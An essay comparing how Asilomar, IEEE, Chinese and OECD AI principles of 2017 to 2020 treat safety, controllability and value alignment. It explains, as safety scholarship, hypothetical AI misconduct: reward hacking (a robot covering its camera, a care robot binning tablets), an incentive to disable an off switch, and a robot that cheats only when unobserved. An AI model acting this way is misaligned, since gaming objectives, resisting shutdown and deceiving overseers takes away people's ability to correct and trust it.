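# Safety and value alignment in Chinese and international AI principles, 2017 to 2020

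## The documents, the vocabulary and the long-term safety agenda

AI principles are short public lists of norms for developing, using or governing artificial intelligence (AI), usually without legal force. Between 2017 and 2020, governments, professional bodies, companies and research institutes in China and the West published dozens of them. Many included calls for AI that is safe and respects human values. In the same period, a smaller group of researchers, writing mostly in English, worked on the more specific problem of how to keep AI that matches or exceeds human ability controllable and beneficial. Their research programme, the long-term safety agenda, shared much of its vocabulary with the principles, but the shared terms may not have had the same meaning in both. A call for safe AI could refer to the risks of AI that exceeds human ability, or only to more ordinary hazards, such as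 a delivery robot hitting a pedestrian.

### What the principles were and why so many appeared

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for more than a third. None of the issuers was Chinese, although Chinese statements existed by then. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, pointed out that executives of the internet companies Baidu and Tencent had presented principles in speeches, mostly in Chinese and for a domestic audience.

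Public worry was part of the reason for the surge. Jobin and colleagues describe governments and international bodies setting up expert committees in response to fears about lost jobs, malicious use and biased decisions. They also note that companies might use non-binding rules to avoid binding ones. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) examined 88 documents and proposed six motives in three pairs. An issuer may want to benefit society or to gain a competitive advantage. It may be planning changes inside its own organisation or trying to influence others, for instance to head off regulation. And it may want to look responsible or to look like a leader. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way of inferring motives, but some issuers state theirs openly. India's strategy lists the countries that had already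 published one and concludes that "it is important for India to take the plunge".

Imitation of this kind helps explain why new sets of principles appeared so quickly. Jessica Fjeld, who led a study of principles at Harvard, recalls in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set "every other day". By the end of that year, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), part of a project started by the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, had collected 27 proposals on the general governance of AI. The Chinese state had already called for attention to ethics and policy in its 2017 development plan for AI. Three Chinese texts then came out within three weeks in May and June 2019.

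| Date | Document | Issuer | Legal status | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, December 2017, 2019 | Ethically Aligned Design (versions 1 and 2, First Edition) | IEEE, an international association of engineers | Professional guidance, not binding | 294 pages (First Edition) |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | Open statement with voluntary signatures | 23 principles |
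| 9 April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | Company statement | Four headings |
| 26 May 2018 | Baidu's principles | Robin Li, chief executive | Company statement | Part of a speech |
| 7 June 2018 | AI at Google: Our Principles | Google | Company statement | Seven objectives and four exclusions |
| 3 December 2018 | Tencent's principles | Jason Si, head of Tencent's research institute | Company statement | A speech |
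| 22 May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states | Intergovernmental recommendation, not binding | Five principles, five recommendations to governments |
| 28 May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Research institute's statement, with university and company endorsements | Principles on research, use and governance |
| 31 May 2019 | Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline | China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Draft for comment | 18 articles |
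| 17 June 2019 | Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI | Expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology | Expert guidance, not a law | Eight principles |

The labels in the fourth column simplify the facts, especially for China. The Ministry of Science and Technology backs the Beijing Academy, and TechNode thought it very likely that the ministry had approved the academy's text, though the text carries less weight than a central government document. The industry alliance includes companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, but a think tank under another ministry led its founding, and New America's *Translation* (2019) of the draft pledge calls the alliance a "pseudo-official organization". A Chinese company text may therefore also reflect some official thinking.

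The significance of a mention of catastrophic risk also depends on the document's length. It would take up a large share of a text made up of five one-sentence principles, but in a 294-page document it may be a single paragraph from one committee.

### The long-term safety agenda

People worried about machines more intelligent than themselves before the long-term safety agenda existed, but Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave this worry its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most such tasks about as well as a person, would come before it.

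The core argument starts from misspecified objectives and does not require a malicious machine. Designers cannot specify everything they care about, so they give a system a measurable stand-in. For example, designers who want a clean room might reward a robot for every minute in which its camera sees no dirt. The robot can earn full reward by cleaning or by covering the camera. A clever robot will find the second method, which a feeble one may never discover. Greater capability therefore widens the gap between what the designers specified and what they wanted.

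Bostrom added two claims to explain why a slightly wrong objective could be dangerous and not just a nuisance. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a system does not acquire decent aims by becoming smarter. The second is that capable systems with very different goals will share the same intermediate ones, because a system can usually achieve more of its goal if it has more resources, its goal stays unchanged and nobody switches it off. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong objective would then have reasons to resist the people who noticed the mistake. The argument depends on very capable systems pursuing an objective consistently over long periods, which nobody could test in 2014.

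Resistance to being switched off became a separate research problem, which Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues named in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or shut it down. The difficulty is that a system can often expect a higher score if it disables its off switch. Suppose that a system expects a score of V_on if it keeps running and V_off if it stops, and that its operators will press the switch with probability p. Its expected score is (1 − p) × V_on + p × V_off if it leaves the switch alone, and V_on if it disables it. Disabling the switch therefore gains it p × (V_on − V_off), which is positive whenever running scores better than stopping.

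The obvious fix is to reward the system for being switched off. If the reward is smaller than V_on − V_off, the system still has an incentive to disable the switch. If it is larger, the system has an incentive to provoke its operators into switching it off. If the two are equal, the system is indifferent to being switched off and so has no incentive to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this type and found none that met all their requirements. A principle that people must be able to shut a system down therefore states a goal of the long-term safety agenda without giving a method for achieving it.

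*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, brought these concerns into ordinary machine learning. It discusses "accidents", with a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (negative side effects), or cover up a mess to collect its reward (reward hacking). It cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight), and it should not learn by trial and error what a wet mop does to an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits that work in an office may be dangerous in a factory (robustness to distributional shift, or conditions unlike those of training). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects the list to the philosophers' work. It links side effects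 to Bostrom's story of a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips, and treats scalable oversight as a small version of supervising a mind better than one's own.

Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligence mainly to argue that their case did not depend on it. A set of principles may likewise share many of the agenda's technical concerns without mentioning AGI, so that omission is weaker evidence of disagreement than it first appears.

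### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks, gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar, California. Institutes that study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, took part. CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre in the field, described the meeting as a sequel to one held in Puerto Rico in 2015. The organisers had compiled a long list of existing views and condensed it into draft principles, which they revised after surveying attendees. Small groups then reworked the draft at the meeting. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 final principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

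The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sets out the agenda's own principles. The value alignment principle calls for highly autonomous systems whose "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values". Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who signed, explained it by saying that robots will not revolt, but "they'll just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do". Under the capability caution principle, the signatories agreed to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". They wanted planning and mitigation for risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to the expected impact. They demanded "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that rapidly increase their quality or number. They also asked development teams to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on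 safety standards" and, in a separate principle, opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

Despite its reputation, the document is not only about long-term safety. Only five of its 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues. Thirteen concern ethics and values, including privacy, shared prosperity and the explanation of judicial decisions. No principle calls for an off switch. The principle on human control says that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, but it does not address whether they should be able to take a decision back.

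About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and a larger number of other people signed the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories and reports that the state adopted its endorsement unanimously. The principles were thus prominent and easy to find for those drafting documents in 2018 and 2019.

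English-speaking researchers disagreed over priorities. Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed the principles but feared that talk of superhuman AI was "a distraction" from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted safety researchers to assume that AI would become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Roytburg and Miller trace the later split between AI safety and AI ethics, two research communities that seldom publish together, to the same disagreement.

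### Safety, security and two kinds of alignment

Engineers used the word "safety" long before it became part of the long-term safety agenda. Product safety means that a system works as intended and does not injure people or damage its surroundings. Security is the protection of a system, its data or a country against attack, theft or disruption. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two by intent, with safety dealing with accidents and security with adversaries. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line, where a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals accidental damage. A forger can change the message and calculate a new checksum, so protecting against forgery requires a code made with a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but still vulnerable to remote hacking.

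Lin and colleagues use "AI safety" much more broadly than product safety, to include misaligned objectives and even existential threats. They trace this breadth to the mid-2000s, when the term developed around the long-term effects of AGI. The word "safe" in an English text from 2019 could therefore come from the engineers' tradition or from Bostrom's, and readers have to use the rest of the sentence to tell which.

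"Alignment" is similarly ambiguous. In the technical sense, value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the objectives its designers or users intend. In the social sense, conformity to human values is the demand that AI, its makers and its uses respect a society's norms or rights, and it makes no claim about how a system's objectives come about. A bank could build a lending program that does exactly what the bank wants and discriminates against the poor. That program would be aligned in the technical sense but not the social one. Another bank might mean well but train a program that learns to favour applicants with tidy paperwork, because tidy paperwork was associated with repayment in the past. This is first a technical failure, since the program has learned an objective the bank did not intend.

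The Asilomar principles include both the technical and social senses of alignment with human values. The value alignment principle concerns a system's goals, while under the next principle, human values, systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. China's national principles use the social sense. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), AI development should "conform to human values, ethics, and morality". This requirement applies to development, an activity of people and firms, rather than to a machine's objective.

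### Anquan and kekong

The Chinese word anquan (安全) adds a difficulty because it covers both safety and security, as Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine from Shanghai, explains in a report on Chinese safety researchers. Policy documents often combine it with kekong (可控), meaning "controllable", to form anquan kekong (安全可控).

The fifth of China's national principles has this phrase as its title, and reporters translated it in two ways within days. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, wrote "Safety and controllability", while TechNode (2019), citing the state news agency Xinhua, wrote "security and controllability". The first version might make an English reader think of a system that causes no accidents, and the second of hackers or national defence. DigiChina's translators kept both meanings with "Secure/safe and controllable".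 This was reasonable because the principle covers both. Under it, systems should be robust, which is mostly a matter of safety, and resistant to tampering, which is a matter of security.

Anquan can also cover matters well beyond the AI system itself. DigiChina's *Translation* of an "AI Security White Paper" by a leading Chinese think tank includes monitoring online public opinion as a way to ensure national security. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes technical standards from March 2025 that list 31 risks for AI developers to guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. These standards show how broad the term can be, but they were written for chatbots six years after the national principles, so they cannot establish what the drafters meant in 2019.

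Kekong ("controllable") doesn't specify whether the operator, the company or the state does the controlling. The industry alliance's draft pledge clearly includes the operator, because it requires that people be able to take over a system promptly. Elsewhere the word often appears without explanation. By 2025 it had moved closer to the long-term agenda, and China Daily quoted a Beijing professor who connected "controllable" AI with runaway risks to human survival, but it would be circular to assume that the word already had that meaning in 2019.

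Translation into Chinese also changed some of the agenda's terms. A bilingual version of the *Asilomar AI Principles* on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University renders "safe and secure" as anquan and kekao (可靠), "reliable", presumably because anquan covers both English words. "Value alignment" becomes jiazhi guishu (价值归属), roughly "value belonging", where Chinese researchers now usually say jiazhi duiqi (价值对齐). The principle on capability caution comes out close to its opposite. The English warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, whereas the Chinese says there is no consensus on those limits and warns against setting them too high, which amounts to advice not to expect too much of AI. It is not known how many people relied on this version.

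### Six questions for every text

Six yes-or-no questions about what a text asks for allow a better comparison than counting the word "safety", because the vocabulary is so imprecise. For the Asilomar principles, the answer is yes to every question except the third.

1. Does the text name AGI or superintelligence? "Advanced AI" is too vague to count.
2. Does it treat an AI's objectives as a source of danger? Conformity to human values in the social sense is not enough.
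3. Does it ask that people be able to override or shut down a system? The word "controllable" alone does not qualify.
4. Does it mention catastrophic or irreversible harm?
5. Does it call for research on future risks, as distinct from present ones such as bias and loss of privacy?
6. Does it warn against a race? General praise of cooperation does not count.

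## What IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design said

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with more than 400,000 members that also writes technical standards. In December 2016, a month before the Asilomar meeting, it released a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document on the ethics of AI, for public comment. The draft had eight chapters, including one on AGI and superintelligence that set out the long-term safety agenda in more technical detail than the Asilomar principles did. Version 2 (December 2017) kept this chapter, but the First Edition (2019) left it out.

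A separate committee wrote each chapter of Ethically Aligned Design, and more than a hundred people took part. The committees listed "issues" and offered "candidate recommendations" on each. Having separate committees helps explain why two chapters use "alignment" in different senses. The AGI committee was concerned with the objectives a system pursues, while the committee on embedding values was concerned with the customs of the people around the system. In the executive summary, IEEE called for technologies "aligned to humans in terms of our moral values and ethical principles", which could mean either.

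### The AGI chapter in version 1

The chapter "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)" is seven pages long and covers four issues. It opens by claiming that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. IEEE's committee used "capability" to mean the ability to optimise more complex objective functions (the scores a system tries to maximise), with more autonomy and in more domains. The committee cited Amodei and colleagues, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky on what can happen when designers specify an objective wrongly. It took reward hacking, distributional shift and unsafe exploration from the list by Amodei and colleagues.

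The committee also cited Bostrom (2012) and Stephen Omohundro (2008) and repeated, without reservation, the argument that capable systems will probably seek resources and protect themselves unless their objective function explicitly discourages this.

The committee wanted research teams to put much more effort into safety as capabilities grow, and to adopt a "safety mindset". It adapted this phrase from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who described the habit of looking for ways in which a system could fail. IEEE then listed five goals for every AI research team:

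1. Contribute to research on known safety problems. The committee pointed to the list by Amodei and colleagues, a research agenda by Jessica Taylor and colleagues (2016), and work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) on robots that learn what a person wants.
2. Make systems transparent, so that operators can follow their reasoning, and share debugging tools.
3. Build secure environments for testing systems that may be unsafe, including "boxes" that cut a system off from the outside world. Babcock and colleagues (2016) and Yampolskiy (2012) had done preliminary work on these.
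4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or an unexpected jump in their own capability. For unfamiliar data, the committee cited Siddiqui and colleagues (2016).
5. Ensure that systems are corrigible in the sense of Soares and colleagues. The committee also cited Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau (2016), who worked on systems that people can safely interrupt.

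The transparency goal covers more than explaining individual decisions. Teams should understand why a system works in enough detail to know that it will avoid the listed failures, even after its capability grows rapidly or it moves from a small test environment to a large world. The corrigibility goal is also demanding, because the committee told teams to "ensure" a property that its own source, Soares and colleagues, did not know how to produce.

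The second issue is that safety may be hard to add later. IEEE's committee compared two extremes. One is the brain, which natural selection produced by trial and error. Reworking a brain so that people could trust it with unchecked power would be "quite an engineering feat". The other is a perfectly rational and understandable machine. The committee expected real systems to fall in between, because developers combine deliberate design with automated search. It advised teams to consider alignment when they choose a method, because some methods produce systems that are much easier to align and changing method late may be difficult.

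The committee used the programming language C as an analogy. A program in C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero, which takes less memory than storing the text's length in front of it. But a program that copies the text may continue until it reaches the zero, even if the text is longer than the space available, and overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Attackers still exploit this weakness decades later. The committee suggested that the designers of C might have avoided it if they had considered security as well as memory and elegance.

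The committee therefore recommended that dangerous systems be "safe by design", meaning that they would be safe without extra precautions if everything went according to plan. Its counterexample was a system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and is stopped only by the restrictions they have placed on its actions. Boxes, tripwires and monitors are still useful, but as a backup. Yampolskiy and Fox had taken a similar position in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, rejecting proposals to limit harm by constraining what AI systems do and calling for systems built to maximise what humans value.

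Under the third issue, the committee recommended review boards, citing Yampolskiy and Fox. It argued that researchers will face increasingly complex ethical and technical questions, including whether some AI systems, or the simulations they run, have moral weight of their own, and that researchers may be too optimistic about their own work. It therefore recommended that boards of impartial experts follow projects from the beginning, as they do in medicine, and decide in advance which events will trigger a special review. It suggested holding one when a system greatly exceeds expectations, improves itself rapidly or fails to be corrigible. The committee named Google DeepMind and Lucid AI as companies that had already set up boards.

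Under the same issue, the committee asked for designs that lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This is hard to reconcile with corrigibility, because the more completely a system obeys its operators, the more the outcome depends on who they are and what they want. Review boards might reduce the problem by supervising the operators, but the committee did not discuss the conflict.

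The fourth issue is that future AI could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. IEEE's committee thought it could bring unprecedented prosperity and transform global politics, but that a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed". The committee wanted researchers to discuss safety problems freely across companies and countries, and to be able to report poor safety practice to the wider research community without fear of retaliation. It was more cautious about openness in other research and, citing Bostrom (2016), said teams should weigh the benefits of openness against the risks of disclosure.

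The chapter ends with what Bostrom called the common good principle, under which anyone who builds superintelligence should do so only to benefit all of humanity, guided by broadly shared ethical ideals. IEEE encouraged developers to adopt it as a norm. The committee did not say how to determine which ideals are broadly shared.

The committee cited 18 works, most of them by people working on long-term safety, but its language was milder than Bostrom's. The chapter refers to behaviour that becomes "increasingly dangerous" and to small defects with "a very large impact", but doesn't use the words "catastrophic" or "existential". It gives no date or probability for AGI. All its recommendations are for researchers, developers and their institutions, not legislators.

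### Version 2 and the public's comments

Version 2 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "autonomous and intelligent systems" throughout the document. Explore AI Ethics (2017), a website that reproduced the outline, quotes IEEE's explanation that there was "no need to use the term artificial intelligence" for tools that extend human intelligence or for robotics. IEEE's mission had been to train "every technologist" to put ethics first, and Version 2 extended it to "every stakeholder" in design and development. The new version kept the AGI chapter and the advice to consider safety early.

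IEEE invited comments on version 2 and published them unedited. Its *EADv2 Feedback* lists 73 submissions, 16 of them from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. Others came from Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and GoodAI, a company working on general AI. No respondent listed a Chinese affiliation, so the comments do not indicate how Chinese engineers received the AGI chapter.

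Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, sent IEEE one of the most detailed responses on safety. Vlad agreed with the AGI chapter's advice in theory but doubted that companies would follow it. In Vlad's experience, teams often neglected safety work even on existing automated systems, usually because managers were focused on schedules and costs. Vlad proposed that companies be legally required to bear the cost of the accidents they cause. This objection exposes a gap in the committee's advice, which asked research teams to work more carefully without addressing who would pay for it.

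Vlad also questioned how new the problem was, arguing that autonomous systems are a subset of automated systems, so engineers could adapt existing safety rules and avoid repeating mistakes that others had "paid dearly" for. The AGI committee would presumably have agreed about ordinary failures. But it argued that a very capable AI system might have an incentive to protect itself by preventing repairs, which a conventional control system does not have. How far existing practice can be extended therefore depends on whether that argument is correct.

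Vlad drew on engineering experience in two comments related to corrigibility. In one, Vlad asked IEEE to call for a manual bypass wherever possible, so that users could override a system in exceptional circumstances. In the other, Vlad pointed out that stopping is not always safe. An aircraft's flight management system, for example, must keep working in some reduced form because a complete stop can cause an accident. Requiring that operators be able to shut a system down is therefore incomplete for systems on which people's lives depend from minute to minute.

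Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, objected to self-regulation in general. Nippoldt said it had failed in banking, car making and pharmaceuticals, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. The criticism also applies to the AGI committee's review boards, because the committee wanted impartial members but left the job of setting up the boards to the organisations they would oversee.

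### The omission from the First Edition

The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has no AGI chapter. Its acknowledgements thank three committees for chapters that could not be included "for timing reasons". These chapters were on AGI, autonomous weapons, and extended reality, which includes virtual reality. Once they had passed review and IEEE had accepted them, they could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication. It is unclear whether the AGI chapter ever did.

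The First Edition plausibly left out the AGI chapter because it was not ready in time. IEEE described the committees' work as ongoing and gave the same reason for leaving out extended reality, a subject far removed from superintelligence. Nothing in the First Edition suggests that reviewers had rejected the AGI chapter. But a version of the chapter had been public for more than two years, and other committees finished in time, so timing alone does not explain why this chapter needed longer.

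Whatever the cause, omitting the AGI chapter from the First Edition weakened the chapter's standing. IEEE presented the First Edition as the culmination of three years' work, while the AGI recommendations remained "candidate" recommendations in drafts. The First Edition's executive summary lists common warnings about AI, including harm to privacy, discrimination, loss of skills and risks to critical infrastructure. The phrase in the summary that comes closest to the missing chapter's subject is "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being".

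### Embedding a community's values

The chapter on embedding values, by contrast, grew from 14 pages in version 1 to 29 in the First Edition. In version 1, IEEE's committee on the subject began by distinguishing values from norms. It found it hard to imagine a part of a computer program that directly corresponds to a value such as dignity. Norms are more manageable because they are instructions to act in certain ways in certain contexts, such as knocking before entering a bedroom. If a system follows a community's whole network of norms, it will also reflect the community's values, even though no part of the program contains them.

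The committee divided the work into three steps. Designers first identify the norms of the community where a system will operate, then implement those norms in the system, and finally evaluate how well the system's norms fit those of the people around it.

For the first step, IEEE held that values "are not universal" but mostly specific to user communities and tasks. A community could be anything from a family to a nation, and a self-driving car needs different norms from a hospital robot in the same town. Laws are relatively easy to find because they are written down, but people express social norms through behaviour, language, customs and objects. The committee therefore wanted researchers from several disciplines to study these norms and make the results available to designers.

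Norms can also conflict, which the committee called moral overload. A system may have to satisfy the law, its owner's financial interests and several social values at once. IEEE recommended giving priority to values shared by larger groups of stakeholders, even against the wishes of the manufacturer or the client. It also recommended that designers record their reasons so that an outsider can follow them. The committee suggested resolving disputes with a "Common Good Principle" from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, which is unrelated to Bostrom's principle of the same name about superintelligence.

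Favouring the larger groups works against the smaller ones. The committee did ask designers to pay special attention to vulnerable people and to involve them in the design. It defined vulnerability broadly, to include children, prisoners and factory workers beside a 400-pound robot. But it gave no rule for cases in which a majority's shared values themselves disadvantage a minority.

The second step was implementation, and IEEE's committee admitted that nobody was sure how to build norms into a computer system. It described two approaches. In the top-down approach, engineers write rules or principles that the system uses to judge possible actions. In the bottom-up approach, the system learns about human values from experience, much as a child slowly learns which behaviour is acceptable. The committee noted that AI systems could not imitate a child's ability to feel pain and empathise with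 others.

The committee listed "machine ethics", "value alignment", "safe AI" and "friendly AI" among several names for the same field of research. The AGI committee could reasonably have objected that a system can be dangerous even if its designers have thought carefully about ethics. A keyword search for "alignment" would find both chapters of version 1 but would not distinguish the word's social sense from its technical one.

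For the third step, IEEE preferred "compatibility" to alignment as the goal, because people do not expect machines to behave exactly as humans do. For example, people have norms about how others express emotions that they do not apply to machines. They may also expect a machine to destroy itself if that would prevent harm to a person, which they would not ask of a neighbour. The AGI committee, however, had warned that capable systems would probably try to preserve themselves, so it saw meeting this expectation as an unsolved technical problem.

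Ethically Aligned Design proposed evaluating systems before and during use, with measures such as people's trust in them and approval of them. It suggested special test zones, like those in Japan, and tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. It also conceded that even a system's programmers could not guarantee its "value alignment", and that there was no agreed method for certifying it. It called for regulators, users and developers to define a minimum level of value alignment together and give third parties the means to check it.

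Two respondents to version 2 challenged the whole approach. Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources, asked IEEE whether the aim should be to put values into machines at all, or to make every member of a design team think about the consequences of their work. Vlad wanted engineers to build ethically neutral systems whose values users could set, like a knife that people can use well or badly. This avoids imposing one culture's values on another, but it leaves the choice of values to whoever owns the system. It also assumes that a system will reliably pursue the values its users select, and ensuring that it does is the technical alignment problem.

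In the First Edition's executive summary, IEEE still required designers to identify the norms of the specific community where a system would operate. The First Edition also changed version 1's term "autonomous agents" to "quasi-autonomous agents".

### One care robot in two care homes

The example of a care robot shows how this method differs from value alignment in the technical sense. Version 1 cites a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative on whether such a robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. Respondents thought the answer depended on who owned the robot.

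Suppose a company sells the same robot to two care homes, where one of its tasks is to help residents take their medicine. In the first home, residents and their families expect staff to know about every missed tablet. In the second, residents consider their medicine private and expect the robot to remind them once and then leave them alone, so a robot that followed the first home's norms would fail there even if it worked perfectly. Designers following the method would interview people in both homes, program the robot to report missed tablets only in the first, and then find out whether residents and staff approve.

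Now suppose the designers have understood the first home correctly and want residents to take their tablets. They give the robot a point for each empty medicine cup. The robot learns that it can empty a cup faster by tipping the tablets into a bin than by persuading a reluctant resident to swallow them. The error is in the objective the designers gave the robot. More interviews would not have prevented it, because they already knew what the community wanted. A similar error could occur in the second home or any other.

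The method's third step might reveal the problem, since staff could notice tablets in the bin during a trial. This would work for a simple robot, but a more capable one might empty the cups properly whenever staff are present, because it has learned that they take away points when they see it cheat. Its trial results and approval ratings would then be excellent. The AGI committee was addressing failures like this, which tests of behaviour alone may miss, when it asked researchers to understand why a system works.

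The two problems also need different solutions, and solving one would leave the other in place. To choose between the homes' norms, someone has to decide whose expectations count, and better engineering cannot settle that. To stop the robot from throwing away tablets, designers need a better way to convey an objective that everyone in the home already agrees on.

### What the eight general principles include about safety

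Version 1 of Ethically Aligned Design had four general principles: human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. It also had a slight connection to the long-term safety agenda, because IEEE recommended a text on transparency in safety-critical systems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The First Edition has eight principles: human rights, well-being, data agency, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence.

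None of the eight principles is titled "safety", though several deal with it. Under effectiveness, IEEE asks creators and operators for evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. Under competence, creators must specify the knowledge and skill required for "safe and effective operation", and operators must have them. These are product safety requirements like those for other machinery. Under human rights, IEEE adds that society must assure the "safety and security" of systems so that they benefit people.

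Under the First Edition's principle on misuse, creators should guard against "all potential misuses and risks". Vlad had complained to IEEE that the corresponding passage in version 2 "barely mentioned" safety, even though misuse can be unintentional. The word "risks" is broad enough to include accidents, but it doesn't show whether Vlad's comment had any influence.

Transparency is narrower in the First Edition than in the AGI chapter. IEEE requires that the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable". This would help someone who was refused a bank loan, or a crash investigator. The AGI committee had wanted to know in advance how a system would behave if its abilities or surroundings changed dramatically, and explanations of past decisions may not help much with that.

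The clearest difference is in how the First Edition describes technical dependability, one of the three "pillars" on which its principles rest. It says people should be able to trust systems to accomplish "the objectives for which they were designed" reliably and safely, while advancing the values they were meant to reflect. By this standard, a system fails if it does not achieve its objective, whereas the AGI committee was concerned about a system that causes harm by achieving the wrong objective. The First Edition calls for people to monitor whether systems meet ethical goals, so such a case could still be discovered, but the principles do not identify a badly chosen objective as a danger in itself.

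IEEE recommends that systems "always be subordinate to human judgment and control" and that governments and industry identify decisions that people should never delegate to them. The recommendation does not require an off switch or a system that cooperates when operators correct it.

### The six questions

In the answers below, the First Edition column covers its executive summary, conceptual framework and general principles, where IEEE set out what should apply to all kinds of systems.

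| Question | Version 1 (2016) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name AGI or superintelligence? | Yes, in a whole chapter | Only in the name of the missing chapter and its committee |
| Does it treat an AI's objectives as a source of danger? | Yes | No |
| Does it ask that people be able to override or shut down a system? | Yes, as part of corrigibility | Not explicitly, though systems should be under human control |
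| Does it mention catastrophic or irreversible harm? | By implication only | No |
| Does it call for research on future risks? | Yes | No |
| Does it warn against a race? | Not in the AGI chapter; the weapons chapter warns of proliferation and escalation | No |

In Version 1, the AGI committee asked for systems that people can shut down, which the Asilomar principles do not ask for. But the committee did not warn that competition might lead developers to neglect safety, as the Asilomar signatories did a month later. It came closest when it remarked that commercial development gives companies reasons to be less open.

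Both earlier versions included the AGI chapter, and IEEE says they informed its work with the United Nations, the European Commission and the OECD. Anyone at the OECD who consulted a complete copy before 2019 would therefore have had access to the long-term safety agenda's main arguments and a list of its papers.

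## What the OECD AI Principles said

Governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in Paris on 22 May 2019 as part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first standard on AI agreed between governments. The first section has five principles for everyone involved with AI, covering inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, accountability, and the robustness, security and safety of AI systems. The second has five recommendations to governments, on subjects such as research funding and retraining workers. Neither section includes any of the IEEE committee's arguments about AGI. An OECD Recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out.

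The OECD wanted people to trust AI partly so that they would use it. The preamble describes trustworthiness as "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI" and mentions turning it into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". It also calls for policy that preserves economic incentives to innovate.

### Safety as a property of products

Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". In conditions of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", they should function appropriately and "not pose unreasonable safety risk".

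The OECD's wording on safety resembles that of consumer law. Under the European Union's General Product Safety Directive of 2001, a product is safe if it presents no risk, or only minimal risk, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The United States Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 aims to protect the public from "unreasonable risks of injury". A kitchen knife meets such a standard even though it can cut people, because a knife must be sharp to be useful, but a knife whose blade comes loose does not. Similarly, the maker of a driver-assistance system should expect some drivers to look at their phones while it is on, and design for that.

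The rest of Principle 1.4 covers how to achieve this. Those responsible should ensure the traceability of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, investigators could then find out whether the training data included enough cyclists and who had decided that it did. Those responsible should also continuously apply "a systematic risk management approach" to every phase of a system's life, to address risks including privacy, digital security, safety and bias.

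Risk management of this kind is standard practice in digital security, and the preamble cites an earlier OECD Recommendation on that subject. Security specialists list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how damaging each event would be, reduce the largest risks and accept the rest. They repeat the process because both the network and its attackers change. The method works well when failures are common enough to estimate and small enough to recover from, but the long-term safety agenda is concerned with a failure that might happen only once and leave nobody able to correct it.

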